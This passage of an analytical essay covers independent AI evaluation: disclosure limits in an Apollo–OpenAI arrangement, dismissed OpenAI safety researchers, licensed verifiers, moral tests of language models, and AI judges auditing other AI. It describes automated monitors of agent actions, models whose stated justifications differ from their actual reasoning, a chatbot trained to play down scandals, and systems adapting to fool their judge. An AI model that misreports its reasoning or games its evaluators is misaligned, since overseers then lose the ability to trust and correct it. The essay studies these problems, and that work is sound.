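Apollo Research has negotiated a compromise with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect what readers can check. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

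The compromise works less well for what employees say. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. Suppose a developer at OpenAI tells Apollo that a manager ignored two written warnings about a monitoring system. If Apollo can't get the warnings and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and that this limited its conclusions, but it has to leave out the accusation. Apollo wouldn't need OpenAI's confirmation for a test of the monitoring system, because it could run the test again. The rule probably does little harm to the technical evaluation but makes the pilot a poor way to examine anyone's conduct.

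Evaluators may also hold back even when no contract requires it. METR and Redwood revised the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also acknowledged that worry about deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

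### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a 9 October statement in which the company's research leaders said the breach went beyond what the three had described in public. The leaders said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, which they said the company encouraged. They gave no details, saying that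 employment matters are usually private.

Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to contact with evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

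Korbak's account is slightly different. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no examples and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the true reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

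Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report whose unnamed sources alleged that the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said that the misconduct went further than that. Both sides' accounts involve contact with evaluators, but they differ over whether the researchers broke a legitimate rule and whether the company used it as an excuse. An outsider can't settle this without seeing the evidence from OpenAI's investigation and the policy the researchers supposedly broke.

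The dismissals could discourage other staff from helping evaluators, whoever is right. CNBC quoted a post in which Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Even a careful employee might now avoid an evaluator if the boundary between helping an evaluator and leaking is unclear. OpenAI could reduce that fear by stating publicly where the boundary lies, and an outside body could review cases like this one in confidence, as an employment tribunal might.

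Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI has not done so, and METR was one of the four assessors in November. But the pilot's approved lists give OpenAI much more control over who talks to whom, and an evaluator might reasonably see that as part of the same dispute.

### The comparison with credit rating agencies

Some people want governments to license private verifiers so that evaluators depend less on the AI companies they examine. The policy non-profit Fathom introduced a version of this in 2025. The government would set safety standards in terms of results, such as a maximum level of risk, and license organisations to check whether companies met them. Companies could choose whether to take part, and those certified by a licensed verifier would get partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier that did its job badly could lose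 its licence.

Keller Scholl, a policy analyst who studied the economics of AI at the research organisation RAND, thinks this would repeat a famous mistake. *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares the verifiers with credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks bundled loans together and paid the agencies to rate the bundles. If one agency would not give a bundle the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a more lenient competitor. The government also certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were too small to threaten their survival, while refusing a rating would have lost them business immediately.

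An invented example shows how the incentives work. Suppose an AI company that pays a verifier $5 million wants a certificate for an unsafe model. If the verifier refuses, the company takes its business elsewhere. If it agrees, there is perhaps a 2 per cent chance that something goes wrong, the government blames the verifier, and it loses a licence worth $50 million. The expected cost of agreeing is therefore only $1 million. Refusing would be more profitable only if the chance of losing the licence exceeded 10 per cent. Honest people might refuse anyway, but their firm would shrink while less scrupulous rivals grew.

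Scholl thinks the market would correct this less well for AI than for other products. Someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code because they don't want it to burn down. A buyer of AI may prefer a system with minimal checks if the harm would fall mostly on strangers. Assigning verifiers at random would stop companies from shopping around, but he argues it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods.

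Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, has much the same fear. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence would give them something to lose if they did. He has also argued that separating technical findings from political decisions would help protect the facts from politics. Scholl replies that vaccines are safe and have become political anyway.

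Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill in Congress in July that includes licensed verifiers. Fathom helped draft it. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed California's two laws, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told one of the federal bill's sponsors that he liked its verifier provision. The companies' approval would probably not reassure Scholl.

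Freedman is right that a licensed verifier would be better than an evaluator whom a company chooses under no standard, which is the usual arrangement now. But as Scholl points out, losing a licence is a weak threat if governments rarely revoke one, and they might hesitate to close one of the few firms able to do the work. The objection to random assignment seems less serious. A public body could assign verifiers and give more work to those whose findings held up when another team repeated their tests. Verifiers would then compete to find faults and would have no reason to please the company.

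O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues warn that when audits are compulsory, companies tend to do the minimum, and assessors then find it harder to persuade anyone to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary tests that companies carry out for show, and thinks a strong law would prevent them. Both problems are plausible, but a company that cooperates voluntarily can stop as soon as the findings become embarrassing.

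### Who audits the auditors

At present, evaluators mostly report on themselves. Under AEF-1, they answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Outsiders know from SecureBio's answers that it had four days instead of 20. This information is valuable, but the standard could not make OpenAI provide all 20. METR has also adopted a conflict of interest policy under which it weighs a person's possible bias against the skills the work needs.

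Finding people without conflicts of interest would be difficult. Freedman estimates that only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses the safety of complex systems, said that anyone with enough expertise has probably met the people they examine. AVERI, which campaigns for independent audits, has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage describes these donors as people who want more accountability. That may well be true, but an opponent of his proposals could use the donations against him.

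Evaluators can check one another. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in September asking companies to admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their work so that others can judge its quality. If METR and Apollo separately examined the same training run and only one of them found a problem, others could learn something about both groups from the disagreement.

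California's registry could eventually become more useful than a list of names by requiring evaluators to file their conclusions before a system's release, along with how much time they had and what access the company refused. The state could later compare these filings with a record of incidents, much as the Connecticut researchers compared lawyers' application files with their disciplinary records. This would let the state identify evaluators that repeatedly approved systems that later caused harm, although it would need to allow for what each company had withheld from them.

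## AI systems that take moral tests

AI systems may be easier to examine than the people who build them. A researcher can give a publicly available language model the same moral test hundreds of times in a day, without asking an employer for access or worrying that someone will lose their job. Good answers might count as evidence about the model, and perhaps about its makers.

### The Defining Issues Test again

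In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) gave the DIT to seven language models. They used five of the original test's six dilemmas, leaving out the one about a doctor and a suffering patient because most of the models would not answer it, presumably due to content filters. They also wrote four new dilemmas that no model could have seen in training. In one, a software engineer called Timmy has promised to officiate at his best friend's wedding but then finds a bug that threatens customers' privacy and that only he can fix.

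A language model may favour whichever item comes first in a list. The researchers therefore put the 12 considerations in eight orders and the three decisions in all six possible orders, making 48 versions of each dilemma. A model that ranked items at random would average a P-score of 30.56.

GPT-3, the oldest of the seven, scored 29.84. It often picked the first, third, fifth and seventh items, whatever they were about. GPT-4 scored 55.68, within the 53 to 63 range that earlier surveys found for graduate students. The other five did about as well as college students or average adults. Engineering students averaged 32.53 in the EPFL review, though they took the newer version of the test.

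GPT-4 did much better on some dilemmas than on others. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that it scored 87 out of 90 on whether a school principal should stop a controversial student newspaper. On whether to report an escaped prisoner who has since led an exemplary life, it scored 31, while random ranking would score 25. GPT-4 probably hadn't just memorised the published test, because its scores average 55.6 on the five old dilemmas and 55.8 on the four new ones.

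Khandelwal and colleagues also repeated the test in five other languages. GPT-4's score was almost as high in Spanish (54.12) as in English, but fell to 47.43 in Swahili and 42.39 in Hindi. The biggest drop, from 64 in English to 27 in Hindi, was on the dilemma about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife. Machine translation may explain part of the drop, although native speakers checked the translated dilemmas. People's moral judgements also shift somewhat in a foreign language. But a fall almost to chance level suggests that GPT-4 may not have understood the question in Hindi, which is what an examiner would suspect of a graduate student with the same results.

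Even the English score proves little. Researchers trust a person's P-score because they have compared such scores with people's education and conduct, but those comparisons don't apply to a language model. Tanmay and colleagues also could not explain GPT-4's result, because OpenAI had not disclosed the training data. They suggest either that the data contained many examples of principled reasoning, most likely from the stage when people rate a model's answers, or that moral reasoning emerged as the model got better at reasoning in general. If the ratings were responsible, the score may mostly reflect which answers the raters preferred.

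### Right answers and right reasons

Researchers have since built many other moral tests for AI, but most share some of these problems. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 evaluations and found that most used ready-made scenarios, in which someone has already noticed the moral problem, and scored the model's verdict but not its reasoning.

Some newer tests try to fix this. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) assesses five aspects of moral competence, including whether a model can identify the morally relevant features of a situation and notice missing information. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) grades the reasoning as well as the outcome. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that models met 77.5 per cent of MoReBench's criteria on avoiding harm but only 41.5 per cent of those on logical reasoning. The models seem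 better at avoiding harmful advice than at arguing for the advice they give.

These tests rest on a distinction between moral performance and moral competence, which Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, set out most fully in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, explained to the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that performance means giving morally appropriate answers, while competence means giving them because of the considerations that matter morally.

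Suppose a chatbot advises someone not to lie to their spouse. It might have based this advice on how the lie would affect the spouse, or on the disapproval that usually follows the word "lie" in its training text. An examiner who asked only about ordinary lies could not tell which. If the lie were meant to protect a surprise party, a chatbot that took account of the effect on the spouse should change its advice, while one that relied on the word "lie" might not.

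Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. As Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, explain it, nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in the answer. *Nature*'s authors propose several ways to test for it:

- Ask questions that the model can't have met before, designed so that guessing the expected answer leads it astray. One of their examples involves an odd family relationship created by artificial insemination, which a model relying on resemblance might mistake for incest.
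- Put the same question in different words and formats. In one earlier study, models gave directly opposite answers depending on whether they had to write a short reply or choose from a list.
- Change one detail at a time. Telling the model that the lie is for a surprise party should affect its answer, but telling it that the day is Tuesday should not.

They don't think a clever test can solve every problem, because moral norms vary between cultures and professions. They suggest the world may need a joint effort to write tests for particular cultures. May himself does not believe current systems have moral competence, but thinks future ones might.

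Nobody can inspect the process behind a person's moral answers either, so examiners judge people by their answers across many cases. The proposed tests would judge models the same way, but they would need stranger questions than tests for people do. A person who answers a hundred unfamiliar questions well is unlikely to be relying on memory, but a language model could be, because it has learned from much of what people have written on the internet, including discussions of moral tests.

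Researchers can also look inside a model, but the results so far are inconclusive. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, recorded which of a small model's artificial neurons stood out as it answered 54 moral prompts. Only about 5 per cent of those neurons had descriptions related to ethics. These ranked higher when the model faced a choice between one death and five than in most other prompts. The researchers do not claim that these neurons caused the answers. Testing this would require altering the neurons and seeing whether the answers changed.

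### Adding the word "not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (January 2026), Elkins and Chun tested how far a model's moral position depends on wording. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, two each from seven fields such as medicine and finance. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a shop that would be easy to rob.

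Each model had to agree or disagree with four versions of a proposal. The two short versions were that he should rob the shop and that he should not. The two longer ones were that he should save his daughter even if it means robbing the shop, and that he should not save her if it means robbing the shop. The researchers asked for 30 answers to each version and collected about 27,000 in all. They counted a model as supporting the robbery if it agreed with a positive version or disagreed with a negative one.

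| Wording | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| They should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| They should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| They should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 100% | 57% | 44% |

A coherent respondent who opposes robbery should agree that the man should not rob the shop. Yet support for the robbery among the US commercial models rose from 40 to 98 per cent when the word "not" was added to the proposal.

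The table exaggerates the problem, as Elkins and Chun acknowledge. Disagreeing with "he should not rob the shop" may mean that robbery is permissible, not that he should do it. The last version changes more than one word, since disagreeing with it may express sympathy for the daughter. The models also had to choose an answer before giving their reasons.

To check the count, two people read a sample of 198 answers. Of the 102 that the researchers had counted as supporting the action, 39 did not support it, and in most of those the model's reasoning opposed it. After correction, support across all the models was 34 per cent with the plain wording, 26 per cent with "not" and 42 per cent with the last version. These figures vary far less than the headline figures, though changes in opposite directions by different models could cancel out in an overall average.

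The problem persisted when the researchers removed the randomness from some models' answers. Letting a model reason first seemed to help. Elkins and Chun measured the gap between a model's highest and lowest rates of support, on a scale where 0 means that wording makes no difference and 1 means a complete reversal. Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without its reasoning mode and 0.20 with it. Psychologists have known for decades that framing also affects people. But an examiner who asked each question only once would not know whether the answer reflected the model's view of robbery or the question's wording.

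### Challenging the answer

Henselmans and colleagues published a different kind of test in September 2026. They did not decide in advance which answers were right. They asked whether a model could defend whatever answer it gave, using 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferable option. The test has four steps:

1. The model reaches a verdict. The researchers keep the reasoning that came before it separate from the justification that the model then presents.
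2. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifies the type of argument and asks the critical questions that go with it.
3. The first model answers them.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 grade whether the claims are acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. If they disagree about whether a defence failed, a person decides.

For example, a model might argue that a nurse should report a careless colleague because patient safety matters more than loyalty. The questions might then include whether a private warning would protect patients just as well.

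All nine models engaged with the questions, and most defended themselves well. A defence counted as a failure if it got the lowest mark on at least one of the main criteria. GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 1.0 per cent, and six other models had rates between 3 and 13 per cent. The rates were much higher for Llama 3.3, at 50.6 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 54.8 per cent.

Claude's poor result mostly reflects hedging. Models that did badly tended to qualify their claims under questioning, and only 2.1 per cent of all the graded defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. A thoughtful person often qualifies a claim after hearing a good objection, and Henselmans and colleagues concede that their grading can't distinguish this from evasion. Claude and GPT-5.4 graded their own defences as well as the other models'. This seems to have made little difference to Claude's result,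 because GPT-5.4 judged Claude's defences about as harshly as Claude did.

The comparison between reasoning and justification may matter more to an examiner. The researchers could see the reasoning of eight models. On at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each of these models justified its verdict with a different type of argument from the one it had used to reach it. Arguments about consequences made up about 8 per cent of the reasoning and 16 per cent of the justifications. A reader who saw only the justification would be misled about how the model had decided. Nobody outside OpenAI could make this comparison for GPT-5.4, the model that did best, because its reasoning was encrypted.

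Henselmans and colleagues conclude that, on these dilemmas, their results disprove the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis, in which a model that only imitates moral reasoning collapses under specific questions. That conclusion seems right but limited, because people's writing on ethics is full of objections and replies, and a good enough imitation would include those too. The researchers also report that the same models were less coherent in another of their studies, on moral verdicts by AI agents.

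A model may not act on its moral opinions, either. In *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, a preprint, GPT-5 consistently condemned morally questionable acts but often helped with them when asked. It refused completely in a comparison case where the user had stated a malicious purpose. Helping isn't always hypocritical, since one can disapprove of a harmless act and still think it's another person's choice. But the gap between judgment and behavior resembles the one Schwitzgebel and Rust found among ethics professors.

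### Ethics exams after chatbots

These results make it harder to examine people with written tests. If a model can pass an ethics exam, a developer who takes the exam at home can pass it by copying the model's answers. GPT-4 was already good enough at the DIT in 2023 for this to work, and the test's checks for careless answers would not catch the copying. An employer could supervise the exam and ban phones and computers, but candidates could still have a chatbot explain the scoring system beforehand.

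Follow-up questions would once have exposed a candidate who had borrowed an answer, but they may no longer work in a remote interview, since most of the models in the September study could answer them too. Answers to face-to-face questions about the candidate's own work would be harder to fake. For example, an examiner could ask the developer of the bank's credit model when they noticed the gap between men and women and whom they told, then check the answers with the developer's boss.

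People are also easily impressed by a well-written answer. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, from 2024, found that participants rated an AI's moral evaluations higher in quality than people's, even though the AI did not pass as human. May told the UAB Reporter that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the Ethicist, an advice column in *The New York Times*. A critic quoted by Scientific American objected that crowd workers reading quickly are not better judges of advice than Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the column.

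The critic has a point, but an interview panel may also read quickly. If a system can write admirable advice and then reverse its position because of one extra word, such advice can't be strong evidence of a settled character. It is probably slightly better evidence when a person writes it unaided, because moral reasoning is modestly linked to conduct, but examiners can no longer assume that the person had no help.

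### What a system reveals about its makers

A system's good behaviour might still seem to reflect well on its developers, since their choices shaped its answers. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, argues that the company's judgements enter its Claude models through its choice of principles, prompts, labels and thresholds, and its decisions about deployment. For example, people disagree about what "respectful" means, but training requires a rule or a score. The study calls producing one "moral compression", and whoever does it has to decide which disagreements to leave out.

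Elkins and Chun's results offer some support for the inference. Larger models were only somewhat more stable than small ones, and the researchers concluded that stability seems to depend on specific choices in training. A company that tested for instability and spent money on fixing it would deserve credit. Outsiders can check a system's behaviour, unlike a mission statement.

However, the same developer can produce very different systems. On Elkins and Chun's scale of sensitivity to wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.42. The margins of error are wide, so the true difference may be smaller. Even if it is real, it would not show that Anthropic's staff were less ethical when they built Haiku. Similarly, Grok's better results with its reasoning mode switched on do not reflect a change in the ethics of xAI's developers.

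A company that cared only about money would still want a chatbot that customers found polite and trustworthy, and could train it to do well on published moral tests. Suppose that 90 per cent of conscientious teams produce a well-behaved system, and that 70 per cent of careless teams do too because customers demand it. If an examiner initially thinks a team is equally likely to be conscientious or careless, a well-behaved system should raise the chance that the team is conscientious only from 50 to 56 per cent. A badly behaved system should lower it to 25 per cent.

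These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why bad behaviour can be more informative than good behaviour. If most teams can make a system behave well, whatever their motives, then bad behaviour suggests that something went wrong. It doesn't identify who was at fault, since a developer may have objected, as one did at the bank.

A model's answers to a moral test are safer evidence of an organisation's care than of anyone's character. The evidence is stronger if the examiner also knows how the makers responded to a fault. A model that changes its answer when someone adds "not" may come from a team that never ran the test, or from one that saw the results and released the model anyway. The answers are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart an examiner would need the company's test records and the name of the person who approved the release.

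## AI systems that audit the ethics of AI systems

In 2016 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, proposed that one line of AI programs should do the work and a second line should supervise and audit it. They argued that when a driverless car does something wrong, people often can't tell whether the fault lies in its original programming or in something that happened inside the system later.

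The Etzionis would have taken the moral standard from the machine's owner. Their "ethics bot" would analyse a person's behaviour and, if they bought recycled paper and gave money to an environmental charity, instruct their car to use cleaner fuel. The Etzionis saw the Nest thermostat as a simple version because it monitored a household for a week and then set the temperature to suit the residents. But when a Nest thermostat moved up to two degrees away from people's preferences to save energy, so that the standard was no longer entirely their own, many of them rejected the setting. AI audits today raise the same issue, because the company that made a system often also writes the standard for judging it.

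### How an AI judge works

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model that receives a list of criteria, called a rubric, and a transcript of what another system said or did. It returns a score, often with reasons.

Suppose a bank wants to audit a chatbot that answers questions about loans. The rubric might have an AI judge rate, from 1 to 5, how fully the chatbot disclosed the cost. If a customer asks what a loan will cost in total, and the chatbot mentions the interest rate but leaves out a large fee, the judge gives it a 1 and cites the incomplete answer. The bank can repeat this for every conversation the chatbot has had.

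Few organisations could afford to pay people to do that. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 for two AI judges to score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human markers would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

AI companies also produce far more material than people could read. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An automated monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. Another system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those transcripts go to a person. Anthropic would need more than 200 full-time readers to spend five minutes on each flagged transcript.

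Anthropic also uses its models to rate its own work. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does, on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. In August, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic acknowledged in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development that its own models had made the ratings.

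The index measures who did the work, not whether anyone behaved well. Its figure will be too high if the rating model overstates Claude's contribution and too low if it overstates the supervisors'. An outsider can't tell from the figure which error occurred. A moral audit could have the same weakness. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor its key metrics.

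### The circularity argument

An audit is circular if its standard or its examiner comes from the same source as the thing it audits. The argument against using AI systems as moral auditors goes as follows:

1. People want a moral audit of an AI system because they can't assume that its developers gave it good values.
2. An AI judge is also an AI system, and its moral judgement also depends on how developers trained it.
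3. So people can't assume that the judge has good moral judgement.
4. They could ask another AI system to audit the judge, but they would have the same doubt about that one.
5. AI audits therefore can't be the only reason to trust an AI system.

The argument seems sound, but it doesn't show that an AI judge's verdict is worthless. A judge with poor values could still notice that a chatbot left out a fee. How much the verdict is worth depends on what the judge has in common with the system it audits. The word "circularity" covers three different problems.

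One problem is that an AI judge trained on much the same material as the system it audits may have the same blind spots. If a bank's chatbot steers customers from poor neighbourhoods towards expensive loans, a judge that has never learned to connect postcodes with discrimination will probably pass the chatbot.

Another problem arises when the same developers decide both what the system should value and what the rubric should reward. A company might train its chatbot to play down the company's scandals, as some AI systems reportedly do, and then write a rubric that leaves them out. Even a perfectly accurate AI judge from another company would give that chatbot full marks, and so would a human marker using the same rubric.

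The last problem is a regress, in which each auditor needs another auditor. Human evaluators have this problem too, but people can end the chain with something they can inspect themselves, such as a court's published reasons or a record of what happened. A chain of AI judges might never reach anything that people can inspect.

### What a second judge adds

An invented example shows why shared blind spots matter so much. Suppose an audit covers 1,000 AI systems, 100 of which have a serious moral flaw. The judge misses a fifth of the flawed systems, so 20 of them pass, or 2 per cent of all the systems. The auditor then adds a second judge, which on its own also misses a fifth of flawed systems.

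| Second judge | Flawed systems that pass | Share of all systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2% |
| Makes independent errors | 4 | 0.4% |
| Misses half of what the first judge missed | 10 | 1% |
| Has the same blind spots | 20 | 2% |

Ten judges with the same blind spots would also leave the figure at 2 per cent, although the company could truthfully say that ten auditors had agreed.

Agreement between the judges can be misleading. If neither judge raises false alarms, two independent judges will agree on about 97 per cent of the systems, while two with identical blind spots will agree on all of them, even though the second catches nothing the first misses. A better check is to give both judges systems already known to be flawed and count how many of the first judge's misses the second catches.

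Independent judges also create more work for people. If each judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 900 sound systems, one judge flags 45 of them and two independent judges flag about 88 between them. Someone has to investigate these false alarms, or the auditor will fail many sound systems.

### Whether judges prefer their own answers

Researchers have mostly studied a narrower fault called self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own text, or text by related models, more highly than it deserves. The best-known early evidence comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a 2024 paper by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng. They had language models summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 then compared their own summaries with summaries by people and by other models, without being told who had written each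 one.

All three models preferred their own writing, most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in ways that changed how well they recognised their own writing, and the better the models recognised it, the more they preferred it. A reader of the researchers' online post suggested a simpler explanation, that a model judging an answer in effect answers the question itself and compares the two, so two copies of the same model will tend to agree even when both are wrong.

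A model's preference for its own answers is hard to prove unfair, because those answers may really be better. In April 2026, Yang and colleagues tried to get around this by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 requests, such as one for an easy way to clean a showerhead. Two other models scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated answers within a quarter of a point as equally good. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

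The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model chose a given answer both times when it had written neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat, made by the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74 per cent of pairs, against a baseline of 43 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias, choosing its own answer in 19 per cent of pairs, against a baseline of 42 per cent.

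Seventeen of the 20 models had a statistically significant bias, eight towards their own answers and nine against them. More capable models were not reliably fairer. Thirteen could usually tell a good answer from a clearly worse one, but only three of those were close to neutral about their own answers.

The method is somewhat circular, because two AI judges decided which answers were equally good. As a check, three human experts grouped answers that were hard to tell apart, and the two methods agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs. The baseline may also remove less than the researchers hoped, because a model that scores long answers highly and also writes them will seem to prefer its own work, even if it can't recognise it. But its scores would mislead anyone relying on them either way.

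Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argued in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (January 2026) that much of the earlier evidence for self-preference in LLM judges had another explanation. Studies had often counted a judge's vote for its own wrong answer as self-preference. But a judge that got a hard question wrong may have little idea which answer is right, and may vote almost at random. The researchers therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counted as self-preference only the extra votes the judge gave its own answer compared with the replacement.

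They applied this correction to four earlier experiments, using 37,448 comparisons. Only 51 per cent of the initial findings stayed statistically significant, and about 90 per cent of the measured self-preference disappeared. The result reversed on the 2024 news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones, though another AI model, GPT-5, judged which summaries were inferior.

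Some self-preference remained. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 62 per cent, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues accept that the bias exists, but they think researchers have exaggerated it and often attributed it to the wrong models.

The votes that the correction removed may be the bigger worry for an auditor. Without the extra 19 points, Qwen2.5-72B still gave other models' wrong answers about 43 per cent of its vote on questions it had got wrong itself, which is not much better than tossing a coin. If a judge is this unreliable on questions it can't answer, it will be least useful for auditing a system with the same gaps in its training.

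The results also vary by task. In the January study, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers on general knowledge and coding but not on maths. In the April study, it favoured other models' answers. An auditor therefore can't measure a judge's bias once and subtract it from every later score. Neither study was about ethics, so an ethics auditor would need to test a judge on transcripts like those it will mark.

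### Systems that adapt to the judge

An AI judge that works well today may become less reliable because people use it. Dietz's *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* describes how this can happen with search tools and the AI systems built on them. Researchers compare a judge's scores with human scores on existing systems, and the judge does well. Developers then build the judge, or something like it, into their new systems because it improves the results. Those systems now produce output that the judge scores highly, so its scores partly measure how closely they copy the judge. A worse system can then get a better score, and companies may adopt it.

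Dietz compares this to defining the top 20 results from one search method as the correct results. That method would then get a perfect score regardless of its quality.

The same thing could happen to a moral judge. Suppose it gives chatbots higher scores for acknowledging both sides of a dilemma, and developers use those scores in training. A chatbot might learn to begin every answer by saying that reasonable people disagree. Its scores would rise, but a person who read a dozen of its answers would notice the formula.

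Auditors can use several AI judges, hide the labels or vary the instructions, but Dietz points out that developers can build all of these methods into their systems too. Dietz thinks human judgement is different because nobody can install it as a reusable component. That is mostly right, although AI companies already train models on people's ratings, and a model can learn to produce what raters like. Fresh human judgement is a better safeguard, which is why Dietz wants people to recheck the AI judge in every round of development. The paper is an argument based on experiments with search systems, and it does not measure how widespread the problem is.

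### Ways out of the circle

The most direct remedy is for people to check a sample of the judge's work, which needs to include transcripts the judge passed as well as those it flagged. The 50 or so transcripts a week that reach a person at Anthropic are the ones its automated review ranks highest. Reading them can reveal false alarms, but a random sample of the rest would better reveal what the system missed.

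The sample doesn't have to be very large. If 2 per cent of the systems that passed are flawed, a random sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.4 per cent are flawed, the sample would need to be about 750 for the same chance. These figures assume that reviewers recognise the flaws they see, which isn't guaranteed. Researchers at IBM and the University of Notre Dame found that people's criteria change as they see more of a model's output, so a reviewer may mark the hundredth transcript by a different standard from the first. Having two people mark some of the same transcripts in different orders would help detect this.

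An auditor could also use judges from other companies. This should reduce self-preference, and it may reduce shared blind spots, though models from different companies often learn from much of the same text. A judge also needs to be good enough for the task. In *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), two judges assessed the same responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to criticism. GPT-4o rated Claude as good at telling sound criticism from unsound, but the stronger GPT-5.2 found that Claude often gave way to pressure. Both judges were OpenAI models assessing an Anthropic model, so using a judge from a different company did not prevent GPT-4o's error.

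Testing the judge on cases with known answers would have exposed this sooner. An auditor can plant transcripts in which a system plainly lies or hides a test result, and count how many the judge misses. The judge must not have seen these cases before, and Dietz adds that it must not be able to guess the answers. In ethics, cases with known answers mostly have to involve conduct that nearly everyone condemns, so they can test whether a judge notices concealment, but not whether it is right about which definition of fairness a bank should use.

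When there is no agreed answer, an AI auditor can still check the reasoning. Chang and Geng's auditor isn't given the correct answer and checks only whether each step supports the conclusion. They tested it on 500 maths problems, each with a confident but wrong hint added. The hints cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 96.2 to 90.2 per cent, but accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent after the audit and another attempt. A similar check on moral reasoning could catch a chatbot that abandons a good argument because the user objects, but it would also pass a well-constructed argument from an immoral premise.

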